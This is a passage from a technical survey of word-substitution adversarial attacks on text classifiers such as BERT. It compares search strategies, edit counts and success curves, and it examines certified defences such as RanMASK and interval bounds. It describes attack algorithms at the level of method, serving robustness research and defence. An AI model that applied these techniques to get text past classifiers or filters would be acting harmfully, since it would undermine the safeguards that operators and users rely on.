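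Failing this test is only weak evidence against greedy search, because submodularity has to hold for every pair of sets and one small violation is enough to fail. The result also depends on measuring the score as a probability. When the wrong class is unlikely, equal increases in the classifier's underlying score raise its probability by larger and larger amounts. In the six-word example, the effects on the underlying score add up, but changing word 6 raises the wrong-class probability by 14 percentage points on its own and by 22 after word 4. Changing the words with the largest effects first still finds the minimum number of changes in that example.

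This distortion doesn't fully explain the BERT example. "Get" multiplies the probability by 1.12 on its own and by 1.18 after "cinema". At such low probabilities, the two factors would be almost equal if the effects added up in the underlying score. The two words therefore reinforce each other, but only slightly, and the text is still very far from changing its label.

Yoo and colleagues suggest that attacks on transformers such as BERT may be approximately submodular. This is compatible with the counterexample, because greedy search can work well when violations of submodularity are small. Their benchmark is consistent with this, since full greedy search performed nearly as well as more thorough searches.

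### Revising earlier changes

Liu and colleagues designed a local search that doesn't depend on diminishing returns. It starts from the original text and at each step tests all possible insertions, deletions and exchanges. An insertion replaces an original word, a deletion puts an original word back, and an exchange swaps one replacement for another. For example, if "like" has replaced "love", an exchange could change "like" to "favor". The search makes the change that raises the wrong-class score most, and stops when the attack succeeds or no change helps.

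With insertions alone, this is the full greedy search. The other two moves let the attacker undo an early choice that turns out badly.

The group proved a lower bound on the score a local search reaches when no single change can improve it. If f is submodular and at least one word has more than two candidates, that score is at least half of the best possible. When f isn't submodular, the bound shifts depending on how strongly returns increase. The group also tried every possible altered version of one SST-2 sentence to find the optimum. For that sentence, the lower bound was close to 0.5, and the local search came close to the optimum.

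Neither result limits the number of edits. The underlying problem allows every word to be replaced, and the search restores an original word only if this raises the wrong-class score. A replacement that adds little or nothing to that score therefore stays in the text.

Allowing full greedy search to revise its earlier changes added little. Against BERT on IMDB texts of up to 100 words, the success rate rose from 91.2% to 94.2%, and the average number of queries from 3,967 to 4,332. In the other five comparisons, the success rates differed by less than one percentage point. Full greedy search checks the whole text before each change, so fewer of its early changes need correcting.

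Local search improved more on TextFooler's method, which ranks the words once. On MR, success against BERT rose from 78.6% to 92.9%, while the average share of changed words fell from 10.0% to 8.6%. It used 614 queries per text instead of 128. The edit rate fell even though local search succeeded on more texts, presumably including harder ones.

### Edit counts on Yelp

Liu and colleagues also compared local search with the left-to-right search in MORPHEUS, but reported only success rates and query counts. They didn't evaluate the quality of the adversarial texts, including how many words had changed, because the attack deliberately produces non-standard grammar.

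Random order, which Yoo and colleagues included in their benchmark, is the closest measured substitute for left-to-right order. Both orders ignore how much each word matters, and the attacker otherwise treats each word almost the same way under both.

The benchmark also includes beam search, which at a width of 8 keeps the eight best altered texts after each round of changes, whereas full greedy search keeps one. Beam search can therefore find a combination of replacements even if the first wasn't the strongest. The results below are for BERT on 1,000 Yelp reviews, with synonyms from a word embedding.

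| Search | Success rate | Average queries | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search, width 8 | 42.7% | 5,546 | 3.20% |
| Full greedy | 39.5% | 810 | 3.41% |
| Ranking by masking and best replacement (PWWS) | 35.3% | 259 | 4.36% |
| Ranking by deletion | 33.7% | 189 | 6.85% |
| Random order | 29.9% | 61 | 8.18% |

Random order changed 2.4 times as many words as full greedy search. At these rates, a 150-word review would have about 12 changed words instead of five. Beam search changed slightly fewer words than full greedy search but used almost seven times as many queries. Even beam search's count isn't the true minimum, so the real excess over that minimum could be larger.

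The ratio was similar with other sources of candidates. With WordNet synonyms, random order changed 2.3 times as many words as full greedy, and with HowNet, a database that breaks words down into units of meaning, it changed three times as many.

Ranking the words by deletion cut the number of changed words by only 16% compared with random order. Deleting a word shows how much the classifier relies on it, but the word may have no synonym that does any damage. PWWS accounts for this by multiplying the effect of masking a word by the effect of its best replacement, and its edit rate was much closer to that of full greedy search.

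The edit rates cover only the reviews that every method flipped, at most 29.9% of those attacked. Using the same reviews for every method makes the comparison fair, but these reviews were also the easiest. The ratio could be different on harder reviews, such as one that full greedy search flips with 15 edits and random order can't flip at all. The query counts, however, are averages over all the reviews each method flipped.

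Random order is also an imperfect substitute for reading order. If the influential words are scattered evenly, the two orders should need about the same number of edits on average. A left-to-right search needs fewer if reviewers tend to begin with their verdict, because it reaches the influential words early, and more if the verdict comes at the end. The direction of the difference could therefore vary with the kind of text.

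The algorithms also differ in a smaller way. The left-to-right search described earlier keeps the original word when no candidate lowers the correct-class probability. The pseudocode for the benchmark's ranked and random searches has no such check, so it replaces the word anyway. If the code behaved the same way, some of the 8.18% were changes that hurt the attack.

### When more words have replacements

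The constraints on candidates also affect how many extra words a poor order changes. Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Search for a Search Method*, found that words in the benchmark's embedding had an average of only 0.72 neighbours at the required cosine similarity of 0.9. Words with at least one neighbour had an average of 2.63. Checks on part of speech and sentence similarity removed more candidates. A search can't edit words that have no candidates, so strict constraints hide much of the difference between good and bad orders.

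The group tested this on BERT with MR sentences, once with the constraints and once without any. In the unconstrained test, attackers could replace a word with any of its 50 nearest neighbours.

The group also tried much simpler attacks that go through the words in random order and test one neighbour for each, keeping the substitution only if it lowers the correct-class score. One version picks the neighbour at random, and another picks the farthest one in the embedding. A stronger version goes through the text repeatedly, trying random neighbours until the label flips or the attack reaches a limit.

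| Search | Success, constrained | Words changed, constrained | Success, unconstrained | Queries, unconstrained | Words changed, unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full greedy | 20.6% | 9.6% | 100% | 1,112 | 9.2% |
| Ranking by deletion | 17.0% | 11.7% | 99.8% | 148 | 16.4% |
| Random order, all candidates tested | 16.8% | 12.9% | 99.6% | 173 | 20.2% |
| One try per word, farthest neighbour | 12.3% | 11.2% | 78.3% | 11 | 27.1% |
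| One try per word, random neighbour | 11.5% | 11.9% | 68.3% | 12 | 50.6% |
| Repeated random tries | 17.3% | 13.9% | 98.7% | 16 | 37.5% |

With constraints, random order changed about a third more words than full greedy search, and without them it changed more than twice as many. Both searches flipped BERT's prediction for almost every sentence in the unconstrained test, so the larger gap can't be due to one of them succeeding only on easier texts. But many of the unconstrained replacements would change a sentence's meaning, so the figures measure the searches' efficiency more than BERT's weakness.

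Berger and colleagues conclude that simple heuristics are enough for these benchmark tasks, and that the constraints are too strict for useful comparisons of search methods. The success rates support these conclusions. Repeated random tries did as well as ranking by deletion under the constraints, and almost as well without them, using about a ninth of the queries. But the heuristics change far more words. In the unconstrained test, repeated random tries changed four times as many words as full greedy search, a difference that would not appear in an evaluation reporting only success and queries.

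### A cheaper way to rank words

The main advantage of a fixed order is that the attacker doesn't have to rank the words. Ranking by deletion takes one query per word before the first replacement, so it needed three times as many queries as random order on Yelp.

*BinarySelect to Improve Accessibility of Black-Box Attack Research* (Ghosh and Rusert, 2025) reduces the number of queries with a method based on binary search. BinarySelect queries the classifier once with the first half of the text removed and once with the second half removed. It then repeats this on the half whose removal lowered the correct-class probability more, until one word remains. This takes about 2 × log₂(n) queries for a text of n words, or about 16 for a 215-word review. The method stores the results in a tree, so finding the next word usually takes fewer queries.

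In a test on 1,000 IMDB reviews, BinarySelect needed an average of 17 queries to find its first word and 57 to find ten, while a full ranking by deletion needed 231.

BinarySelect often finds different words from the full ranking. In 583 of the reviews, its first ten words didn't include the top word in the full ranking. Ten randomly chosen words missed that word in 921. Removing half of a review can hide the effect of one influential word, especially if the other half contains several weaker ones.

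Ghosh and Rusert then used both methods in an attack on BERT with WordNet synonyms and a limit of 15 changed words.

| Dataset | Selection | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy under attack | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | ranking by deletion | 99.5% | 47.2% | 222 |
| Yelp | BinarySelect | 99.5% | 52.6% | 150 |
| IMDB | ranking by deletion | 97.9% | 54.4% | 317 |
| IMDB | BinarySelect | 97.9% | 70.0% | 173 |

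On Yelp, BinarySelect saved about a third of the queries, and the classifier's accuracy under attack was only five points higher. On IMDB, it saved almost half, but the attack became much weaker. Both versions used the same replacements and edit limit, so the extra failures came from the choice of which words to replace. In those cases, BinarySelect used up its 15 edits, or ran out of useful ones, without flipping the label.

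Without an edit limit, BinarySelect used more queries than ranking by deletion against DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, averaging 526 on IMDB compared with 407. Both methods reduced accuracy to below 4%. BinarySelect saves queries only when the attacker needs a small share of the words, and working through the whole text takes up to about twice as many selection queries as a full ranking.

Ghosh and Rusert didn't compare BinarySelect with reading order. But BinarySelect can give an attacker a rough idea of where to start after 16 queries, which weakens the case for ignoring word importance. A left-to-right search with ten candidates per word can use more than that on its first two words.

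### Restoring words after the label flips

After the label flips, an attacker can also remove unnecessary edits by putting the original words back one at a time and querying the classifier after each change. If the label is still wrong, the original word stays. Otherwise, the attacker restores the replacement.

Trying to restore the original words takes few queries compared with the initial search. With 12 changed words, one pass takes 12 queries. Repeating the process until no single word can be restored takes at most 78 queries if each round restores one word. An attacker could also find the smallest successful subset of the 12 replacements by testing every subset, which would take about 4,100 queries.

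But restoring words can't add a better word that the search never reached. In the six-word example, it reduces the forward pass from four edits to three, but it can't find the two-edit solution, which needs word 6, because the search stopped at word 4. Restoring helps most when the last replacement caused nearly all of the change in the classifier's score and the earlier ones were unnecessary.

*Generating Textual Adversaries with Minimal Perturbation* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2022) presents TAMPERS, an attack based on this idea. TAMPERS first tests every candidate replacement in the original text and ranks the words by the damage their best replacement does. It makes these replacements in order until the label changes, then restores the original word where the replacement did the least damage. A genetic algorithm then searches for new replacements at the positions that are still changed,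 by repeatedly combining and altering a group of candidate texts and favouring the most damaging ones. TAMPERS continues restoring words one at a time until this search fails to find a text that fools the classifier, then returns the last text that did.

This search is more powerful than only putting words back because it also tries new replacements, and a stronger replacement at one position can make up for restoring the original word at another. It still covers only the positions changed before the flip. It also restores words in a fixed order and stops at the first failure, even if restoring a different word would have worked.

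Against BERT, TAMPERS changed 4.3% of the words in Yelp reviews and 2.3% in IMDB reviews, while TextFooler changed 10.6% and 8.7%. The two attacks used different candidates, so restoring words may explain only part of the improvement. TAMPERS is slow, averaging 98 seconds per IMDB review, because its genetic algorithm starts again after each restored word.

Fewer edits don't necessarily preserve the meaning better. In one of the paper's examples, a sentence that begins "A good film with a solid pedigree", TextFooler changed five words, while TAMPERS flipped the label by changing only "good" to "harmless". A reader might well see "a harmless film" as much fainter praise.

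Restoring original words is particularly useful when the initial changes are spread across the whole text. *HQA-Attack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) does this in a hard-label attack that starts from random synonyms. After the label flips, it restores original words one at a time, always choosing the word that makes the text most similar to the original while keeping the label wrong. When it can't restore any more, it looks for closer synonyms for the words that are still changed.

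The group measured the contribution of the restoring step in attacks on a CNN, with a limit of 1,000 queries per text.

| Words changed | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| After the random start | 38.6% | 31.0% |
| Full attack without restoring | 19.3% | 17.2% |
| Full attack | 6.3% | 3.3% |

Without the step that restores original words, the attack changed three times as many words on Yelp and five times as many on IMDB. The share of words changed still fell after the random start, because the later synonym search goes back to the original text and adds replacements until the label flips.

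These gains would probably be smaller for a left-to-right search with early stopping. HQA-Attack starts with more than a third of a Yelp review changed, so its initial replacements are likely to include many of the influential words, wherever they are. A left-to-right search that stops a third of the way through a review can restore words only in that third. To use a more influential word near the end, the attacker would have to continue past the first wrong label, which would take more queries, and restore words afterwards.

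## Success rate as a function of the number of words changed

An average edit count doesn't show how much the counts vary between texts. An attack that flips half of its texts with a single edit and the rest with 20 has about the same average as an attack that needs about ten for every text. A success curve shows the difference because it plots the share of texts flipped within each budget.

### The success curve

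Let S(k) be the share of attacked texts that a search flips with at most k edits. With a greedy search that stops early, an attacker can measure S(k) for every k by running the attack once per text without a budget, rather than repeating it at every budget, and recording the edit count K at the first flip.

Suppose the attacker now repeats the run with a budget of k edits. The search makes the same edits in the same order as before. If K is at most k, it reaches the flip, and if K is larger, it runs out of edits first. The attack therefore succeeds within the budget exactly when K ≤ k, which gives:

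S(k) = (number of attacked texts with K ≤ k) / (number of attacked texts)

For a percentage budget, the attacker counts the texts with K/n ≤ ρ instead. Putting S(k) into the earlier formula as the success rate gives the accuracy under attack at each budget.

This works only if the budget doesn't affect the search path. Left-to-right, ranked and full greedy searches meet this condition because the choice of the next edit doesn't depend on how many edits remain. Beam search also meets it because it adds one edit to each of its texts in every round.

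A search that plans for its budget doesn't meet the condition. In the six-word example, the plain forward pass needs four edits, so its curve shows a failure at a budget of two, but an attacker planning for two edits could succeed by using the cut-off of 0.5. Local search doesn't meet the condition either, because at its budget it can still swap one replacement for another, whereas without a budget it might have changed an extra word.

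For attacks that change many words and then restore some, researchers can count how many of the final texts fall within a limit on the number of words changed. But the attack might have found more such texts if it had been run with that limit from the start.

### Keeping failed attacks in the count

Suppose an attacker runs a search on ten texts. The classifier's label changes for seven of them, after 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 9 edits, and does not change for the other three.

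| Budget (k) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts flipped | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| S(k), out of all ten texts | 10% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| Share of the seven that ever flip | 14% | 43% | 57% | 71% | 86% | 100% |
| Mean edit count of successes | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.9 |

Leaving out the three failures makes the attack look much stronger. The curve then always ends at 100%, even for an attack that flips only one text in a hundred.

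If an attack searched the whole text without success, it counts as a failure at every budget. If a budget or query limit stopped the search after six edits, we know only that K is greater than six, which statisticians call a censored value. The attack then counts as a failure for every budget up to six, and the curve is uncertain beyond that.

Some datasets of attacked texts include only successful attacks, so they can't be used to calculate a success rate. Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, trained a detector of adversarial texts on such a dataset, which suits that purpose. They also note that attacks on transformers still often succeed more than 90% of the time. If there is no limit on the number of words changed, such a figure gives only the right-hand end of the curve of success rate against words changed.

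Another problem is that the mean edit count of successful attacks rises with the budget even though the search is the same, as the last row of the table shows. The mean can also rise when the search improves. Suppose a better search flips the same seven texts with the same edits, and also flips the other three after 12, 15 and 18 edits. It does at least as well on every text, but the mean rises from 3.9 edits to 7.2.

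The median avoids this problem if failures stay in the count. It is the smallest k at which S(k) reaches 50%, which is four in the example. A capped mean also works. It counts every text that needs more than k edits as k, and it equals the area above the success curve:

mean of min(K, k) = (1 − S(0)) + (1 − S(1)) + … + (1 − S(k − 1))

With a cap of ten edits, this comes to 5.7 in the example. It can't rise when a search gets better on every text.

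### Five attacks on BERT

Li and colleagues measured how accuracy under attack depends on the share of words an attacker may change. They ran five greedy attacks on BERT: TextFooler, PWWS, TextBugger, BERT-Attack and DeepWordBug, which makes typos. They varied the maximum share from 10% to 50% on AG News and from 2% to 14% on IMDB.

The purpose was to set fixed limits for comparing defences. Most existing attacks had no cap on changed words and sometimes replaced every word, which the group considered too difficult for any defence to resist. It capped changes at 30% of words for AG News and 10% for IMDB.

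The paper explains the method most fully for another limit, the number of candidates per word. The group held the cap on changed words at 30% for AG News and raised the number of candidates from 10 to 70. Accuracy under attack fell by less and less, and hardly at all beyond 50, so the group set the limit at 50. It then used the same process to set the caps on changed words. It also justified those caps by text length, since 30% of a 44-word news item is 13 words and 10% of a 208-word review is about 21.

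The caps therefore depend on how the attacks performed against BERT. They don't measure how many words an attacker can change before readers notice or the meaning shifts. The group had already set the 30% cap when it chose the number of candidates, so the two choices weren't independent.

With these limits, the group tested BERT and 11 defences on 1,000 texts from each dataset. The table shows accuracy under attack for BERT and two of the defences. FreeLB++ trains BERT on word vectors shifted in damaging directions. RanMASK, covered further below, combines predictions for many randomly masked copies of a text.

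| Dataset and classifier | No attack | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, BERT | 94.5% | 19.1% | 23.5% | 27.2% |
| AG News, FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5% | 55.9% | 41.8% |
| AG News, RanMASK | 91.7% | 37.9% | 45.0% | 49.5% |
| IMDB, BERT | 92.1% | 10.3% | 5.3% | 5.8% |
| IMDB, FreeLB++ | 93.2% | 45.3% | 42.9% | 39.9% |
| IMDB, RanMASK | 92.3% | 22.0% | 18.0% | 36.0% |

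TextFooler was the strongest of the three attacks against BERT on AG News and the weakest on IMDB. The choice of attack can also change which defence looks better. On AG News, FreeLB++ did better than RanMASK against TextFooler but worse against BERT-Attack.

Each figure applies to a single cap on the percentage of words changed. The group varied the cap only for undefended BERT, so the results don't show whether FreeLB++ would keep its lead with a cap of 5% or 50%.

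### Three searches at 5% and 20%

Lei and colleagues give success rates at two budgets for a CNN that labelled news articles as real or fake, emails as spam or not, and Yelp reviews as positive or negative. They compared full greedy search, the gradient attack described earlier and their own method. Their method uses gradients to pick the five most influential words, tests combinations of replacements for all five, and keeps the best combination. It repeats these steps until it succeeds or reaches the budget.

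| Dataset | Full greedy, 5% | Full greedy, 20% | Gradient, 5% | Gradient, 20% | Five at a time, 5% | Five at a time, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 26.2% | 28.4% | 9.9% | 12.8% | 39.7% | 45.4% |
| Spam | 5.1% | 24.9% | 0.9% | 3.4% | 12.9% | 45.3% |
| Yelp | 12.7% | 45.0% | 4.2% | 9.1% | 20.7% | 55.9% |

For full greedy search, raising the budget from 5% to 20% multiplied the success rate by 3.5 on Yelp and by almost five on spam, but added only two percentage points on news. The classifier looks about equally vulnerable on news and spam if only the 20% results are reported, but at 5% the attack succeeded five times as often on news as on spam.

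The news curve may be flat because news articles tend to be long, so 5% of the words already allows many edits. Two points per curve are too few to test this.

These rates probably understate how often the label flipped, because the searches' target was a wrong-class probability of 0.7. The five-at-a-time method also makes K less precise. Two of the five replacements may be enough to flip the label, but the search records all five. The published pseudocode checks the cap only before each round, so the method can exceed it. In a 150-word review, a 5% cap allows seven edits, but a second round could bring the total to ten. If the code worked the same way, this would explain part of the method's advantage at 5%.

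The curve also depends on the classifier. With a cap of 10%, the same method flipped an LSTM's predictions on only about 5% of Yelp reviews, about a quarter of its success rate against the CNN with a cap of 5%.

### Why an attack can only overestimate robustness

A successful attack with K edits proves that K edits are enough to change the classifier's prediction for that text, but a failed attack doesn't prove that they aren't, because a better search might have succeeded. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on the share of texts that are robust at that budget.

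*Word Level Robustness Enhancement* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) shows how much the upper bound can change when only the search differs. The researchers attacked the same classifiers, using the same candidates, with TextFooler's ranked greedy search and with SemPSO, which improves a whole group of altered texts at once. They counted only altered texts with less than 25% of the words changed.

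| Classifier and dataset | Accuracy under TextFooler | Accuracy under SemPSO |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, MR | 47.0% | 24.0% |
| BERT, IMDB | 16.5% | 7.0% |
| LSTM, IMDB | 13.0% | 0.5% |
| LSTM, SNLI | 22.5% | 39.5% |

Judged by TextFooler alone, BERT appears robust on almost half of the MR sentences, but the SemPSO results put the true share at no more than 24%. SemPSO's more elaborate search wasn't always stronger, since TextFooler fooled the LSTM more often on SNLI, where the classifier judges whether one sentence follows from another. The lower figure in each row is the better upper bound on robustness, and the true value could be lower still.

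Random word changes are an even more misleading test of robustness. Huang and colleagues estimated that, for 97.6% of the IMDB texts, BERT correctly labels more than two-thirds of the versions made by randomly changing up to 25% of the words. Yet a deliberate search usually finds a version that BERT mislabels.

A defence can also defeat a search without making the classifier much more robust. Some defences classify many random variants of a text and combine the results, either by averaging the scores or by counting one vote per variant. When Li and colleagues tested both methods with a version of RanMASK that masks only 5% of the words, accuracy under TextFooler was 21.5% with averaging and 68.6% with voting.

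The group attributes the difference to the search. If nearly all the votes go to one class, replacing a single word often doesn't change the count, so a greedy search finds no improvement and keeps the original word. An attack that needed only labels might still succeed.

A certificate gives a bound from the other side. For a text with a certificate that covers d changed words, the minimum edit count K* lies between d and the K of any successful attack:

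d < K* ≤ K

A dataset's certified accuracy at k is the share of its texts that the classifier labels correctly and that have a certificate for at least k changed words. It can't exceed the share of texts that are truly robust to k changes, which can't exceed the accuracy under attack. The comparison requires that both accuracies be measured on the same classifier and that the certificate cover every replacement available to the attack.

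### Interval bounds

In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) certified texts against changes at every position at once. Their attacker could replace each word with one of up to eight neighbours in a word embedding, subject to a check by a language model. The median IMDB review had 10^31 permitted versions, and interval bound propagation covers all of them without listing each one.

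For each word, the method takes the vectors of the word and its permitted replacements and records the lowest and highest value of each coordinate. These values define a box that contains all the vectors. The method then calculates the lowest and highest value that each unit in the first layer could produce from inputs inside the boxes, and uses those ranges to calculate the next layer's, until it has a range for the classifier's score. If every score in that range gives the correct label, no permitted combination of replacements can change the label.

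The ranges are often wider than necessary. Suppose a word and its only replacement have the vectors (0, 1) and (1, 0), and a unit adds the two coordinates. The result is 1 for either word, but the box also contains (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the calculated range is 0 to 2. Such errors can grow from layer to layer until the final range includes both labels, even though no real replacement changes the label.

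Jia and colleagues therefore trained their networks to keep the worst-case loss calculated from these ranges low. Accuracy under attack on IMDB was 75%, compared with 8% after normal training and 35% after training on extra texts with replaced words. Because the 75% was measured with an attack, it is only an upper bound on accuracy under the worst possible substitutions, but they also proved robustness for a large share of the test texts.

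An interval certificate holds at every budget because it allows every word to change. If the calculation fails to certify a text, the text might still be safe at a smaller budget, such as against any three changes.

*Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports no usable result for the method on BERT, because its ranges widen exponentially with the number of layers. The paper's own defence certified 76.45% of texts on IMDB and 90.58% on Yelp against word substitutions.

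*SAFER* (2020) also covers changes at every position, but it treats the classifier as a black box, so it works with BERT. It classifies many copies of a text, each with randomly chosen synonyms, and calculates the largest shift in class probabilities that any permitted attack could cause. It certifies the text if the correct class would still have the highest probability after that shift.

All of these certificates depend on the defender's list of synonyms and don't apply to an attacker who uses another list. SAFER's accuracy under TextFooler on AG News was 46.6% when Li and colleagues gave it the attacker's list, and 31.8% when they gave it a different one.

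### Certificates for a number of words

Randomized smoothing can also certify a text against any change to a limited number of words. RanMASK, by Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, does this without a list of synonyms. It makes many copies of a text, hides random words in each and takes a majority vote over the copies' labels.

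Suppose an attacker changes d words. If a masked copy hides all of them, it is identical to a copy of the original text and gets the same label. Only copies that show at least one changed word can change their vote. For a text of h words with m left visible, the share of such copies is:

Δ = 1 − C(h − d, m) / C(h, m)

C(h, m) is the number of ways to choose m words out of h, and p is the share of copies of the original text that get the correct label. In the worst case, every copy that shows a changed word switches from right to wrong, so the correct class is sure to keep its majority if p − Δ > 0.5.

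Zeng and colleagues use a less demanding condition, because the classifier already mislabeled some of the copies that show the changed words before the attack, and the correct class can't lose those votes. If β is the share of these copies that the classifier labeled correctly, the condition becomes p − βΔ > 0.5. In their experiments, they assume that β is about equal to p, which they estimate from 5,000 masked copies, using a lower limit that holds with 95% confidence.

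Masking 90% of the words in a 44-word news item leaves four visible. The two conditions then require the following shares of correct votes.

| Changed words | Copies that show none of them | Votes needed, worst case | Votes needed, assuming β = p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.9% | 59.1% | 55.0% |
| 3 | 74.6% | 75.4% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 60.6% | 89.4% | 82.5% |
| 6 | 54.4% | 95.6% | 92.0% |
| 7 | 48.7% | impossible | impossible |

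With seven changed words, more than half of the masked copies show at least one of them, so no certificate is possible however confident the classifier is. Masking more words raises the maximum number of changes that can be certified, but leaves the classifier less text to work with.

Setting β equal to p also weakens the proof. Zeng and colleagues tested the approximation by choosing the changed positions at random, whereas an attacker chooses the most important words. In a review where "love" is the only word that expresses an opinion, the copies that hide it contain only neutral words, so they are less likely than the average copy to get the right label. The approximation does not account for this and can certify too many changes, a problem the worst-case condition avoids.

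Zeng and colleagues report a median certificate of five words on AG News with 90% of the words masked. At that rate, accuracy without an attack was 91.1%, compared with 96.2% at 40% masking. On SST-2, the highest median was two words, but it required masking at least 70% of the words, and accuracy fell to 83.3% from 92.4% at 30% masking. They included misclassified texts in the median and ranked them below every certified text, and failed attacks need the same treatment in a success curve.

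These medians are probably one word too high. When the defence masks 40% of the words, a single changed word is visible in 60% of the copies, so neither condition can hold for even one word. Yet the paper lists a median of one word at this rate. A likely reason is that the published pseudocode increases d after each successful check and returns the first value that fails. If the experiments used this procedure, the correct medians are four words on AG News and one on SST-2.

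*MaskPure* (2024) follows a similar procedure and reports a median of at most two words on AG News. It also lists one word at a masking rate of 10%. At that rate, a changed word would be visible in 90% of the copies, so the paper's counts may have the same error.

### How wide the gap is

Certified counts remained small in more recent work on larger models. In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) certified GPT-3.5 by making copies of the text with random words replaced by synonyms, discarding those whose meaning seemed to have shifted, and taking a vote over the rest. They also reran RanMASK and SelfDenoise, a defence that uses a language model to fill in masked words.

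| Defence and source | AG News | SST-2 | Type of count |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK, Zeng and colleagues | 5 | 2 | median |
| *MaskPure* | 2 | – | median |
| RanMASK, Wang and colleagues | 2.78 | 1.24 | mean, shortened texts |
| SelfDenoise, Wang and colleagues | 3.08 | 1.38 | mean, shortened texts |
| CluCERT, Wang and colleagues | 3.51 | 1.58 | mean, shortened texts |

Wang and colleagues had a language model shorten each text to its most important words before certifying it, so their counts don't transfer directly to the original texts. An attacker who edits the original could affect which words the model keeps, and the certificate doesn't cover that.

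Another weakness of CluCERT's proof is that it assumes two copies are identical whenever the changed words are hidden. But CluCERT fills the gaps with synonyms of the hidden words, so a changed word can still influence the copy, which makes CluCERT's figures closer to estimates than guarantees.

In Li and colleagues' test of RanMASK on AG News, with voting and 90% of the words masked, accuracy was 47.9% under TextFooler, which could change up to 30% of the words. The classifier therefore mislabeled more than half of the texts after at most 13 edits in a text of average length. RanMASK's median certificate covers four or five edits. For a typical news item, the minimum number of edits needed to flip the label could lie almost anywhere between those numbers. The two groups used different base models, so the range is only approximate.

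The gap exists partly because TextFooler has to use similar words, while RanMASK's certificate covers any replacement, including "bad" for "good". In a one-sentence review, that change can reverse the true label. A classifier that labels both versions correctly can't have a certificate for even one changed word, so low counts on SST-2 are partly unavoidable.

The rest of the gap comes from the masking. At a masking rate of 90%, RanMASK can also certify at most about six changed words in a 208-word review, because each changed word still has about a 10% chance of being visible. Li and colleagues' cap for IMDB allows about 21 changes in such a review. To certify that many, RanMASK could leave no more than six words visible in each copy, and the classifier would have to recognise the reviewer's opinion from those.

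## Short and long reviews compared

The number of edits an attacker needs to flip a review's label depends on how the classifier combines evidence from different words and how the attacker chooses which words to change. An IMDB review is about ten times as long as an MR sentence, but it may take fewer than ten times as many edits.

### Two models of length

Two simple models give opposite answers. They are derivations from assumptions, not descriptions of real classifiers.

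In the first model, the classifier averages evidence over all the words. Each word has a score, which is positive if the word supports the correct label and negative if it counts against it. The label flips when the average falls to 0. Let m be the average score of the original text, and suppose that each replacement lowers one word's score by δ. Each edit then lowers the average of an n-word text by δ/n, so the attacker needs this many edits:

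K = n × m/δ

The attacker has to change the same share of words, K/n = m/δ, at every length. If m is 0.3 and δ is 2, that share is 15%, or three edits in a 20-word review and 30 in a 200-word one. The share is the same if the classifier adds up the scores instead of averaging them, because a longer text starts with a proportionally higher total.

In the second model, a few words decide the label. A reviewer might call a film "dull" and "forgettable" and spend the rest of the review describing the plot. If the classifier ignores the plot description, a longer one doesn't make the label harder to flip. Two edits are still enough, which is 10% of the words in a 20-word review but only 1% in a 200-word one. A CNN whose filters pass on only their highest scores can behave roughly like this.

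### Why length helps some searches

Both models describe the fewest edits needed for the attack to succeed. Another derivation shows that review length also affects how close a search comes to that minimum.

Suppose the attacker has to lower the score by ten points, however long the text is. The best replacement for each word lowers it by a random amount that averages one point, and these amounts add together. The calculation below draws them from an exponential distribution, so most are small and a few are large.

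A left-to-right search takes these effects in the order they come. It needs about 11 edits on average, because ten edits add up to ten points on average and the last one usually overshoots. Text length has almost no effect on this number, since the search normally stops long before the end of a long text.

A full greedy search takes the largest effects first. Among n words, the expected size of the largest effect is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which is 3.6 points for 20 words and 5.9 for 200. On average, the second-largest effect is one point smaller, and the third is another half point smaller. It therefore takes the four largest effects to add up to about ten points in a 20-word text, but only the two largest to reach ten in a 200-word text.

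| | 20 words | 200 words |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right search | 11 edits | 11 edits |
| Full greedy search | 4 edits | 2 edits |
| Ratio | 2.8 | 5.5 |

A longer text has more words whose substitution can weaken the classifier's prediction. A search that compares positions can pick the best of these words, but a left-to-right search can't because it settles each word before testing the later ones.

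The gap grows even faster with length when one word determines the label and every other word has a slightly damaging replacement. Full greedy search then needs one edit at any length. A left-to-right search also edits every word before the decisive one, which is halfway through the text on average, so its average edit count grows in proportion to length, from about ten in a 20-word text to about 100 in a 200-word text.

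If the classifier averages evidence over the whole text, the ratio between the two searches stays roughly the same as texts get longer, because each search has to change a fixed share of the words. Comparing the ratio on short and long texts therefore tests which model is closer to the truth.

### Yelp and MR

The benchmark by Yoo and colleagues allows a comparison of short and long reviews for BERT. Its random order can serve as a proxy for reading order. The table shows the average share of words changed.

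| Candidates | MR, full greedy | MR, random order | MR, ratio | Yelp, full greedy | Yelp, random order | Yelp, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word embedding | 7.25% | 10.1% | 1.4 | 3.41% | 8.18% | 2.4 |
| HowNet | 6.14% | 9.93% | 1.6 | 2.52% | 7.46% | 3.0 |
| WordNet | 10.26% | 17.28% | 1.7 | 4.76% | 11.16% | 2.3 |

The ratio is higher on Yelp for all three candidate sets. On SNLI, where the texts are also short, it is only 1.2 to 1.3. Averaging alone would have kept the ratio about the same, so the results support the idea that longer texts have more weak points to choose from.

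The edit counts fall between the two models. Yelp reviews average 152 words, 7.6 times the MR average of 20. Full greedy search made 3.1 to 3.6 times as many edits on Yelp as on MR, and random order made 4.9 to 6.2 times as many. If this trend continued, a text ten times as long would need about four times as many edits with full greedy search and six to eight times as many with random order. This is only a rough estimate because it extrapolates from two datasets.

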